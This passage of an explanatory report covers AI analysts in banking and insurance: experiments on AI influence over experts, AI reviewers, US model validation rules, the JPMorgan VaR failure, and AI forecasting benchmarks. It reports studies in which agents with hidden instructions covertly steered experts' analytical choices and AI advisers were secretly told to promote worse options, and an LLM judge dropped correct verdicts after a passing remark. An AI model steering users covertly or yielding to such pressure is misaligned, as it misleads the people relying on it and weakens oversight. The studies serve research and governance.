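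Expertise does not always protect people from being misled by software or by numbers they have seen. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without an older kind of detection software. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. In another experiment, researchers changed the asking prices that real estate agents and students saw before valuing a house. The prices influenced both groups equally, but unlike the students, who admitted it, the agents mostly denied it.

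An insurer may review a reliable AI analyst's work the least carefully. An actuary who has read 50 sound reports has good reason to expect the next one to be sound, and will usually be right.

### Experts and an agent with random preferences

Studies of overreliance usually test whether people accept wrong advice. Hidden assumptions raise a different problem, because tail factors of 1.05 and 1.10 can both be defensible. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) tested who makes the choice between defensible assumptions when an expert works with an AI agent.

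Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, took part in one study. Each played the chief analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that had to decide whether to expand or end an advisory program for its members. They spent about an hour analyzing the data with Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8, then submitted an estimate and a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five choices they faced.

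| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare how farms changed over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only farms in the program |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

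For each participant and each choice, the researchers flipped a coin to decide which option the agent would favor. Participants did not know this. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

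On the four analytical choices, participants went with the agent's option 86 percent of the time. The figure would have been 50 percent if they had ignored the agent, because a coin agrees with anybody half the time. The experiment also makes it possible to estimate how many choices the agent decided. Let d be that share, and assume that nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent. In the remaining choices, the coin matched the participant's own preference half the time, so

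d + ½ × (1 − d) = 0.86

which gives d = 0.72. In other words, about 72 percent of the choices would have gone the other way if the coin had. For the choice of what to measure, the share who followed the agent was even higher, at 92 percent, as Zhang and Coston note.

Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

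The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to choose a recommendation when the coin made the agent favor it, but a difference that large could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The analytical choices may have mattered more. Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82 percent of the recommendations just from which options the agent favored on those four choices, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory and covered only 50 people, so the true figure may be lower. The result suggests that an agent can affect a decision without arguing for it, by influencing how people measure and compare.

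### What the experts reported afterward

The participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. In explaining their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. They may have been honestly persuaded, and so had little reason to credit it. Still, a reviewer reading their explanations would have seen an expert's reasoning and no sign that another expert would have argued the opposite if the coin flip had gone the other way.

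The study has some weaknesses. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started, and the participants had no career or reputation at stake. The agent also had instructions to advocate one side, so an agent that mentions its preference in passing might have less influence. None of this is likely to explain a gap as large as 86 versus 50 percent, because the coin flips were random.

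Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not in itself a mistake, and working with it had clear benefits. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 55 percent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. An insurer that banned such agents to protect its actuaries' judgment might end up with worse reserves.

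The experiment in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) undermines, for choices between defensible options, the usual assumption that an expert who delegates work still makes the decisions that matter. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. Expertise did make a difference in a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 professionals took a company's data science hiring test with the same AI tool. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions, while experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the tool's output. Experts may be better at catching errors than at noticing that an AI has made a defensible choice for them.

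People's impression of an adviser is a poor safeguard. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 non-experts. Some received advice from AI systems secretly instructed to promote a worse product or a worse way of handling a personal problem. The advice raised their odds of preferring the worse option roughly five to eight times, yet 76 to 87 percent still called those advisers helpful.

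Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the best case for both options or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may not be enough, because participants often abandoned a side they had already taken. An insurer could instead have the actuary write down a tail factor and a reserving method before opening the AI analyst's report. The actuary might still change them, but a reviewer could see the changes. A reviewer who uses the same agent to check the report is also less independent than their separate position in the organization would imply.

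### Using AI to review AI

An insurer with too few reviewers could have one AI system check another. Researchers already use AI to review each other's work. *Peer review in the age of machines* cites a survey of more than 1,600 researchers in 111 countries, over half of whom had used AI tools when reviewing manuscripts.

As with repeated analyses, the main difficulty is that the two systems may share errors. Suppose 10 percent of an AI analyst's reports contain a serious error and the AI reviewer catches 80 percent of errors. If it is equally likely to catch any kind, 2 percent of all reports will still contain an error after the review. But suppose half of the errors come from a blind spot that both systems share, so the reviewer never catches those. Then the figure is

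5% + 5% × 0.2 = 6%

A second AI reviewer would reduce the 2 percent to 0.4 percent if its misses were independent. With the shared blind spot, it would reduce the remaining share only from 6 to 5.2 percent. AI reviewers may also be too lenient. In one of the many-analyst studies, the AI reviewer passed more analyses than the human reviewers did.

AI reviewers can also be swayed by other people's opinions. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested LLMs that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task. After a judge had reached a verdict, the researchers had it judge the same work again with a remark that pointed the other way. The mildest remark came from someone who admitted to having "only skimmed this quickly." For Claude Opus 4.7 on four sets of tasks, adding up the results gives:

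| First verdict | Number | Reversed after the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 352 | 141 (40%) |
| Wrong | 127 | 83 (65%) |

The judge was more likely to change a wrong verdict than a correct one, so it was not simply following the remark. But most of its original verdicts were correct, so it lost more correct verdicts than it fixed wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 73 to 61 percent. The remark appeared in the system prompt, where LLMs learn to expect instructions from whoever runs them, and the same words in an ordinary document might have less effect. Even so, an insurer should not tell an AI reviewer what management thinks of a reserve until the reviewer has produced its own assessment.

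### Crediting an AI reviewer only for what it adds

A bank that tests an AI reviewer may overestimate its value. Ordinary software can already check whether a model's code matches its specification, and an AI reviewer that merely repeats the test results will appear to have found the faults itself. In *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) proposes a stricter protocol in which the bank first runs its automatic tests without an LLM, then adds the AI reviewer and credits it with detecting only the faults that the tests missed.

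The protocol uses six versions of an invented credit-scoring model with five planted faults. The automatic tests find three, including a wrong weight that turns a rejected applicant into an accepted one. They miss the other two. In one, the developer's notes describe the model as acceptably calibrated, although it predicted 20 defaults in one group of borrowers that had 45. In the other, a study of a model input lacks the evidence needed to judge how that input affects different groups of people.

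Ahmadi Achachlouei tested the scoring with five scripted reviewers, whose behavior was fixed in advance.

| Scripted reviewer | Faults found | Found beyond the automatic tests | Other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Repeats the test results | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | None |
| Asks for more evidence every time | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary requests |
| Reports every difference as a fault | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 of 14 harmless differences reported |
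| Believes the developer | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Accepted all 3 false claims |

A simple count of faults gives the last four the same score, although none of them found anything new. The protocol distinguishes between them. If the AI reviewer finds a fault that an automatic test could have caught, the bank credits the reviewer and adds that test before the next round, so the reviewer has to keep finding faults that ordinary software cannot.

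No AI agent has taken this test yet, so the results so far show only that the scoring works on behavior designed to be distinguishable. Developing the test did provide a little evidence about real AI reviewers. Earlier versions passed all their own checks but contained nine defects, which the author found in AI-assisted reviews. The author had no reviews done without AI for comparison, so the AI's contribution cannot be determined.

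The protocol also asks whether an AI reviewer saves enough work to justify its cost. Let C be the fixed cost, N the number of reviews, c the extra cost of each review apart from staff time, and r the hourly cost of staff. The hours saved per review must exceed

h = (C / N + c) / r

If an AI reviewer has a fixed cost of $100,000 plus $100 per review, and staff time costs $150 an hour, it must save just over 67 hours per review to break even over 10 reviews, or 14 hours per review over 50. Time that people spend checking its findings reduces the saving.

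Showing that it is safe would take far more cases. If a reviewer makes no serious error in n independent cases, the highest error rate still consistent with that record, at 95 percent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The planned pilot has 12 independent groups of cases, so even a perfect record would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 22 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would require 299 groups. The same formula applies to people. If an insurer plants 12 errors in an AI analyst's reports and its actuary catches them all, the actuary could still be someone who misses one error in five.

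## Model validation rules for banks and insurers

An insurer can test its reviewers by planting errors in reports, but it also needs to check the models behind those reports. Model validation is an organized check that a model is sound and fit for its use. A peer review usually covers one piece of work, while validation continues from a model's design until the company stops using it. Banks have the most detailed rules. US supervisors published general guidance on models in 2011, and large banks set up whole departments to apply it. In April 2026 the supervisors replaced it with a shorter, less strict version that does not cover the newest AI systems.

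### The steps of validation

Suppose a bank has lent $1 billion in mortgages and wants to estimate its losses for the next year:

Expected loss = amount lent × probability of default × share lost on each default

If 2 percent of borrowers in a $1 billion loan portfolio default and the bank loses 20 percent of each defaulted loan, the expected loss is $4 million. One model estimates the probability of default and another estimates the share lost. The developers fitted both models to data from years when house prices rose.

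| Step | What the bank does | Judgment it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists its models and their purposes | Using a model for something its developers never intended |
| Ranking | Rates each model by its importance | Treating an important model as a minor one |
| Conceptual soundness | Examines the design, assumptions and data | Fitting the models only to years of rising prices |
| Outcomes analysis | Compares estimates with what happened | Expecting too few defaults |
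| Monitoring | Watches for changes in customers, products and markets | Assuming that new borrowers resemble earlier ones |
| Documentation | Records choices, exceptions and promised repairs | Approving a model on conditions that nobody checks later |
| Vendor review | Examines purchased models and data as well | Accepting a vendor's assumptions without seeing them |

The inventory depends on what counts as a model. The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The inventory may therefore leave out a manager's manual adjustment to the predicted loss in a spreadsheet, even though that may be the most important judgment in the estimate.

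A model's rank determines how much attention it gets. The agencies use "materiality" to mean a model's purpose combined with the amount of business that depends on it. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may do little more than keep the model on the list and monitor its performance. Giving a model a low rank therefore means that few people will question its assumptions.

Validators are most likely to find a hidden assumption when they examine a model's conceptual soundness, because this involves asking why each choice was made. A validator might ask why the mortgage data begin in 2012 and learn that local house prices have risen ever since. The agencies accept that, for some models, examining the theory may be less practical than using interpretability measures or benchmarking (comparing the model with other models). A bank might use these methods for a model with millions of learned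 weights. But feature attribution, an interpretability measure, could show that the model relies on borrowers' incomes without revealing that prices never fell in its data. Benchmarking would also miss this if the other model used data from the same years.

Banks normally validate a model before first using it. In urgent cases, a bank can use a model before validating it, provided the bank warns users about the model's limitations and considers restrictions such as a cap on how much business depends on it.

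### Assumptions that models share

The agencies also advise banks to assess the risk of all their models together, including any reliance on common assumptions, data or methods. In the mortgage example, suppose the probability of default turns out to be 6 percent instead of 2. The expected loss rises from $4 million to $12 million. If only the share lost is wrong, at 40 percent instead of 20, the expected loss rises to $8 million. But a fall in house prices would cause both errors at once, since more borrowers would default and each repossessed house would sell for less:

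$1 billion × 0.06 × 0.40 = $24 million

A validator who checked the models one at a time might accept a possible threefold error in one and a twofold error in the other, without noticing that the two errors would occur together. An inventory that listed each model's main assumptions would let someone find every model that depends on house prices. The agencies want inventories to support this kind of overall assessment, but they let each bank decide what to record.

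The American Banker opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the original US guidance to a similar mistake. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on complex models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under extreme stress, and too few people challenged the results.

### The 2011 guidance

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance that banks know by the Federal Reserve's label, SR 11-7. Earlier publications had concentrated on validation, but this guidance also covered how banks develop, use and govern models. The OCC (2011) listed three core elements of validation: conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. Banks were to review each model at least once a year. The definition of a model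 expressly included methods whose inputs came from expert judgment, as long as the output was a number.

SR 11-7 was formally only guidance, but examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, and it defines a rule broadly enough to include non-binding statements. The decision therefore does not support the American Banker column's inference that the guidance carried "full supervisory expectation."

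### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

Less than a year after SR 11-7 appeared, JPMorgan Chase approved a faulty model that understated the risk of a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on the portfolio in 2012.

The bank measured the risk with value at risk (VaR). Its daily VaR was the loss that the office should exceed on only one trading day in twenty. VaR does not measure how large the loss might be on that day. In January 2012 the growing portfolio pushed the office's VaR over its limit and contributed to a breach of the limit for the whole bank. Executives temporarily raised the bank's limit because they expected a new model to produce a lower figure soon. Model reviewers approved the new model on January 30. The office's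 VaR for January 27 was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one, for the same positions.

JPMorgan published its own task force's account of the review in January 2013. The model's developer had never built a VaR model and had asked for more support than the bank provided. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. The reviewers knew that this process was prone to error, but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate it. They were also under pressure to finish quickly and required only limited back-testing, which compares a model's past estimates with actual gains and losses.

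One of the spreadsheets contained a mistake in how it measured changes in rates. The developer had intended to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the two calculations would give:

Intended: (110 − 100) / 105 = 9.5 percent

Actual: (110 − 100) / 210 = 4.8 percent

The task force thought this formula had probably halved the measured volatility, but could not tell how much it had lowered VaR. Other differences between the models also affected VaR, so the formula may not explain the whole drop from $132 million to $66 million. In May the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's average first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million.

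A simple test with known numbers would have revealed the wrong formula. The decision to trust the new model was harder to correct. The two models' figures for the same positions differed by a factor of two, which was in effect a warning from benchmarking. But staff in the office believed the old model was too conservative, so they could treat the lower figure as an improvement. They also benefited from it, because it ended the breach and allowed the traders to take more risk.

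Better validation might not have prevented the losses. A US Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, but managers allowed trading to continue. The subcommittee also criticized the OCC for not following up on reports of the breaches and the new model.

### The guidance of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2.

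| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks of all sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Mostly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Effect of not complying | Examiners often treated the guidance as binding | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Inputs from expert judgment | Expressly included in the definition of a model | Not mentioned in the definition |
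| Vendor models | Detailed instructions | Brief principles |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Other AI models | Covered if they fit the general definition | Covered |

Generative AI produces content such as text, and agentic AI carries out tasks with some independence. An AI analyst does both. A machine-learning credit-scoring model remains covered because it does neither.

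In the cover letter to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies attribute the changes to 15 years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling. They wanted an approach that varies with each bank's size and models. Davis Polk says that the agencies presented the revision as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden, and that many people considered SR 11-7 too prescriptive and unclear in important places. The agencies say they excluded generative and agentic AI because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving."

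Under SR 26-2, examiners cannot criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, even if its model review is as weak as JPMorgan's was. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, but showing this may be difficult before any money is lost.

The exclusion of AI leaves a gap that depends on what the AI system produces. Suppose a bank gives an AI analyst its loan records and asks for an estimate of future losses. If the AI analyst fits a statistical model, that model presumably falls under SR 26-2, since the definition does not depend on who wrote the code. If it multiplies some averages in a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet may count as simple arithmetic and fall outside the guidance. In both cases, the guidance excludes the AI analyst itself and the process by which it decided which loans to drop and which method to use. The agencies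 say only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover.

### Critics of the exclusion

The American Banker column accepts that SR 11-7 did not suit large language models and that applying it rigidly was slowing careful use of them, but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. SR 11-7 gave each model an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. When several AI agents work together, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, and a flawed decision can spread before anyone identifies who was responsible. The column cites a Deloitte report in which almost three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21 percent had a mature way of governing them.

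Another column, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, views the exclusion more favorably. It suggests that the technology is changing too quickly for any fixed framework, and that the new guidance recognizes the risk of not using models. Both columns expect banks to govern the excluded systems themselves. The agencies' reasoning has some force, because detailed rules for the AI of 2024 would have been out of date by 2026. But a rule requiring a named owner and an independent reviewer for each system would not have depended on the technology.

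State attorneys general have asked Congress for stricter oversight, while federal agencies are loosening it, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has also asked regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

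### What examiners do about the excluded systems

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, said that the agencies planned to request information "in the near future" on how banks use AI. Such a request would collect views without imposing rules. It was still only a plan in June, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported the same month that examiners had already begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations. The request does not seem to have appeared by early December.

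State supervisors, who oversee about 79 percent of US banks, went further in September. Their national association published a set of questions for examiners to ask about AI, a list of documents to request, and tiers of risk (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

The main federal step came on November 4, when the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what US law has called artificial intelligence, including ordinary systems. The framework has 16 components, from a system's permitted uses to internal audit. The OCC (2026) says the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems than to the models SR 26-2 covers.

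The framework does not bind banks. The OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But it does give them a good idea of what examiners may ask. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, some principles of model risk management may be useful for these systems. Banks may need to adjust how often and how independently they validate a system to account for how quickly it changes, how much its answers vary and how much it depends on vendors that update it continuously.

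The OCC suggests that banks rank systems by the consequences of failure, how much decision-making people delegate to them, and how closely people supervise them. By this standard, a simple program that can send payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. This ranking is sensible for payments but could be misleading for estimates. In the experiment by Herdagdelen and colleagues, the agent had no decision-making authority, yet it determined about 72 percent of the experts' analytical choices. A bank could classify a similar agent as drafting help and review it lightly, even though the agent is in practice choosing the assumptions.

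The OCC discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text. Readers cannot tell from this disclosure which of the framework's judgments the AI first suggested.

### Rules in other countries and for insurers

The consultancy CRA (2026) says national approaches to model and AI risk are diverging. The main authorities outside US banking are the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the Swiss supervisor FINMA and, for US insurers, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC).

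| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK, SS1/23 | In effect since May 2024 | Banks with permission to use their own models for capital requirements. Requires an inventory, ranking and independent validation, and includes AI |
| Canada, Guideline E-23 | Final since September 2025, takes effect May 1, 2027 | Federally regulated banks and insurers. Expressly includes AI and machine learning |
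| EU, Solvency II | In effect since 2016, with revised rules due in January 2027 | Insurers' own capital models, which need a supervisor's approval. Includes rules on expert judgment |
| EU, EIOPA opinion on AI | Published August 2025 | Tells national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI that the EU AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk |
| US, NAIC model bulletin | Adopted December 2023, binding only through the states that issue it | Insurers should have a written program for governing AI, including AI from vendors |
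| Switzerland, FINMA Guidance 08/2024 | Published December 2024 | Expectations on inventories, data, testing, documentation, explainability and independent review of AI |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with high-risk duties postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 | Credit scoring of individuals, and pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance |

The UK definition of a model is broader than the US one. It includes inputs based on expert judgment and outputs that are not numbers. An AI analyst's written conclusion that a reserve is adequate could therefore count as a model's output in the UK. It would not meet the US definition, which requires a quantitative estimate, even if generative AI were not excluded.

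Solvency II has the most developed rules on judgment because insurers' capital models depend on it so heavily. An insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one in 200 years. If each year is independent, the chance that 30 years of data contain even one such year is

1 − 0.995³⁰ = 14 percent

Insurers therefore usually have no data for the most important part of the model, and experts have to judge how bad a very bad year would be. These assumptions must come from people with relevant knowledge and experience, and the insurer must tell internal users how reliable the assumptions are and what their limits are. Under EIOPA's guidelines, insurers should also document important judgments and validate the process that produced them. These rules presume that the expert is a person whom someone can question. If an AI analyst proposed the severity of a one-in-200-year storm, the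 insurer would need a person to adopt and defend that judgment.

Solvency II also requires supervisors to approve major changes to an insurer's capital model and the insurer's policy for changing it. Buying the model from a vendor does not exempt the insurer from any of the tests. These rules are stricter than SR 26-2 but apply only to the models that determine capital requirements.

US insurance regulators have also been working on a tool to help them find out which AI systems an insurer uses and assess the risks to customers and to the insurer's finances. According to Carlton Fields' *NAIC Fall Meeting Lineup*, the regulators planned to try it in several states during 2026, and trade groups complained that the plan lacked detail.

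The EU AI Act would be the most demanding of these rules for uses it classes as high-risk, because it legally requires documentation, logging and human oversight. But it covers few of the estimates actuaries produce. The Act classes a model that prices an individual's health insurance as high-risk, but not one that prices car insurance or estimates a reserve.

### Whether technology-neutral rules are enough

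Many regulators prefer rules that apply to any technology. The OCC describes its approach as technology-neutral, and *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have some suitable tools. This approach has considerable merit, because a hidden assumption about house prices is just as dangerous in a spreadsheet as in an LLM, and rules that depend on the technology give companies a reason to relabel their systems. Yet the OCC and other agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their model guidance because of the technology. Technology-neutral validation is difficult because validation assumes several things about a model that are not always true of AI analysts.

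A validator needs to know what the model is for. The agencies advise developers to start with a clear statement of purpose, and warn that using a model for something else adds risk. The developers of a general-purpose LLM did not design it to estimate reserves, so they have no evidence of how well it does so. A bank or insurer can address much of this problem by defining one permitted use and validating the whole system for that use, including the prompt, the tools and the documents it can read. The OCC's framework begins with this step. If an employee asks the system to do something else, the validation no longer applies, even though the software is the same.

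Validators also need some information about how a model works, but vendors often keep their code and data secret, as they did long before LLMs. Under SR 26-2, banks should still try to understand a purchased model's design, development data and performance, and should monitor its results. IBM notes that SR 11-7 gave more detailed instructions on selecting, validating and customizing such models. For an LLM, access to the training data might be more useful than access to the weights, since the data could show whether it included the cases used to test the model.

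When access is not possible, the agencies suggest benchmarking against another model. This works well if the two models make different assumptions. Two LLMs may share tendencies, as Alizadeh and colleagues found with Claude Code and Codex, so their agreement would be weak evidence. A traditional chain-ladder calculation with every choice written out would be a more informative benchmark, because the actuary could find the step where the two estimates diverge.

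The most serious problem is that validators approve a particular version of a model, but an LLM's vendor may update or withdraw the system on its own schedule. The customer may be able to choose a fixed version, but only while the vendor offers it. By contrast, JPMorgan's old and new models were separate, and the bank could go back to the old one.

Suppose an AI analyst reviewing the liability reserve uses the chain ladder and chooses a tail factor of 1.10 in 30 percent of runs and 1.05 in the rest. After an update, it chooses 1.10 in 45 percent of runs. Every report is still defensible, and a reviewer who reads them one at a time would see nothing wrong. But the average reserve rises from 23.9 million to about 24.4 million, without any change in the claims. To detect such a shift, the insurer could run both versions many times on the same data. The number of runs needed for each version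 is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the shares before and after the update, and 7.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the change with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. For 30 and 45 percent, n is about 160. At the $1.68 per analysis that Miao and colleagues reported, that would cost about $270 for each version, so cost is not much of an obstacle. But the insurer has to know that an update has happened, keep access to the old version long enough to compare them and think of recording the tail factor.

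Technology-neutral principles therefore still apply, but they need additions: advance notice of model updates, a period in which both the old and new versions are available, repeated tests on fixed cases, and a record of which version produced each estimate. A large bank could negotiate these terms with a vendor, but a small insurer might have to accept whatever the vendor offers. Florida solved a similar problem for hurricane models by inspecting them once on behalf of all insurers. No supervisor is known to do the same for the LLMs that banks and insurers use.

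Validation at a single company also cannot show how many others rely on the same system. If 50 insurers use one vendor's LLM and an update slightly lowers its forecasts of medical costs, all 50 reserves could fall together. Each insurer might be reassured to find its reserve close to its competitors'. A supervisor who collected all 50 insurers' model inventories could see the shared dependence, provided the inventories recorded which LLM and version each insurer used.

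## Testing forecasts against what happened

If an update to one vendor's LLM makes 50 insurers' reserves too low, comparing the reserves with the claims the insurers eventually pay will reveal the problem, even though comparing the reserves with one another will not. This suggests a much simpler form of oversight, in which overseers record a forecaster's predictions and score them against what happened, ignoring how the forecaster made them.

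There is a strong case for checking forecasts against outcomes. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected experts disagreed fundamentally about the cold war, and he began collecting predictions to see who was right. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did barely better than chance. He adds that LLMs, like the experts, are good at producing plausible justifications for themselves. An honest count of right and wrong forecasts remains valid even if an explanation is unfaithful or a list of assumptions is incomplete, and it can expose an assumption that nobody thought to test.

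### How scoring works

In a backtest, an analyst applies a method to past cases, using only the information available at the time, and compares the results with what happened. In a live test, the analyst forecasts events that have not happened yet.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30 percent of the events they give a 30 percent chance will happen. The Brier score averages the squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so a lower score is better.

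Suppose an insurer is defending 100 lawsuits and eventually loses 30 of them. Three forecasters had estimated its chance of losing each one.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of losing | Lawsuits lost | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% for all 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% for 20 lawsuits, 15% for the other 80 | 18 of 20, 12 of 80 | 0.12 |
| C | 100% for the same 20, 0% for the other 80 | 18 of 20, 12 of 80 | 0.14 |

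B's score is

[18 × (1 − 0.9)² + 2 × (0 − 0.9)² + 12 × (1 − 0.15)² + 68 × (0 − 0.15)²] / 100 = 0.12

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A does not separate strong cases from weak ones. C separates them as well as B does but is overconfident.

Forecasters cannot expect to improve their Brier scores by misstating their beliefs. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

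p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is lowest when q equals p.

### LLMs and expert forecasters

ForecastBench is a live benchmark that compares AI systems with "superforecasters," people with an unusually good forecasting record. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from databases of things like share prices. It adjusts Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions and converts them to an index:

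Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 50.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still had a modest lead over large language models (LLMs) in October 2025. By July 2026 the lead had probably gone. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish superforecasters' accuracy from that of several AI systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. In October, Harford gave the scores as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for LLMs with no special tuning.

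The superforecasters' answers date from July 2024, so the institute has to adjust for people and AI systems having answered different questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that the superforecasters also worked largely alone, although teams do better, and hardly updated their answers. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

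Metaculus, a forecasting site, gives the same questions to ten professional forecasters and to AI forecasting systems, or bots, which can't see the professionals' answers. It then compares the professionals as a team with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports the latest scores in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

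| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in spring. On short-term questions about public events, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human experts.

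### Forecasts that lean on a market price

For questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. The price reflects the judgment of many other people, so a forecaster's good score may partly measure those people's skill. Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, calculated in *The Copier Line* (2026) that an entry repeating the price unchanged would score about 70.9 on these questions. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better. Superforecasters, who also saw the price, scored 75.6, and Cassi AI's system scored 76.6. In a stricter test against more recent prices, no entry clearly beat the market once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons.

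ForecastBench ran its own basic LLM forecasters with and without the market price. They typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is hardly better than that of always answering 50 percent. An insurer has no market price for its own reserve, so the lower score may be the better guide to how well such a system would forecast it.

The stronger systems search for evidence and probably depend less on market prices. The Metaculus bots nearly matched the professionals without seeing their answers, although they may have found market prices elsewhere. Other results suggest that markets are hard to beat. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average of several LLMs' forecasts had about twice the market's Brier score (lower is better), even after adjusting for the market's advantage of continuous updating. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on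 US interest rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market. According to its rationale for one forecast, the system had relied heavily on market data.

### Forecasting economic experiments

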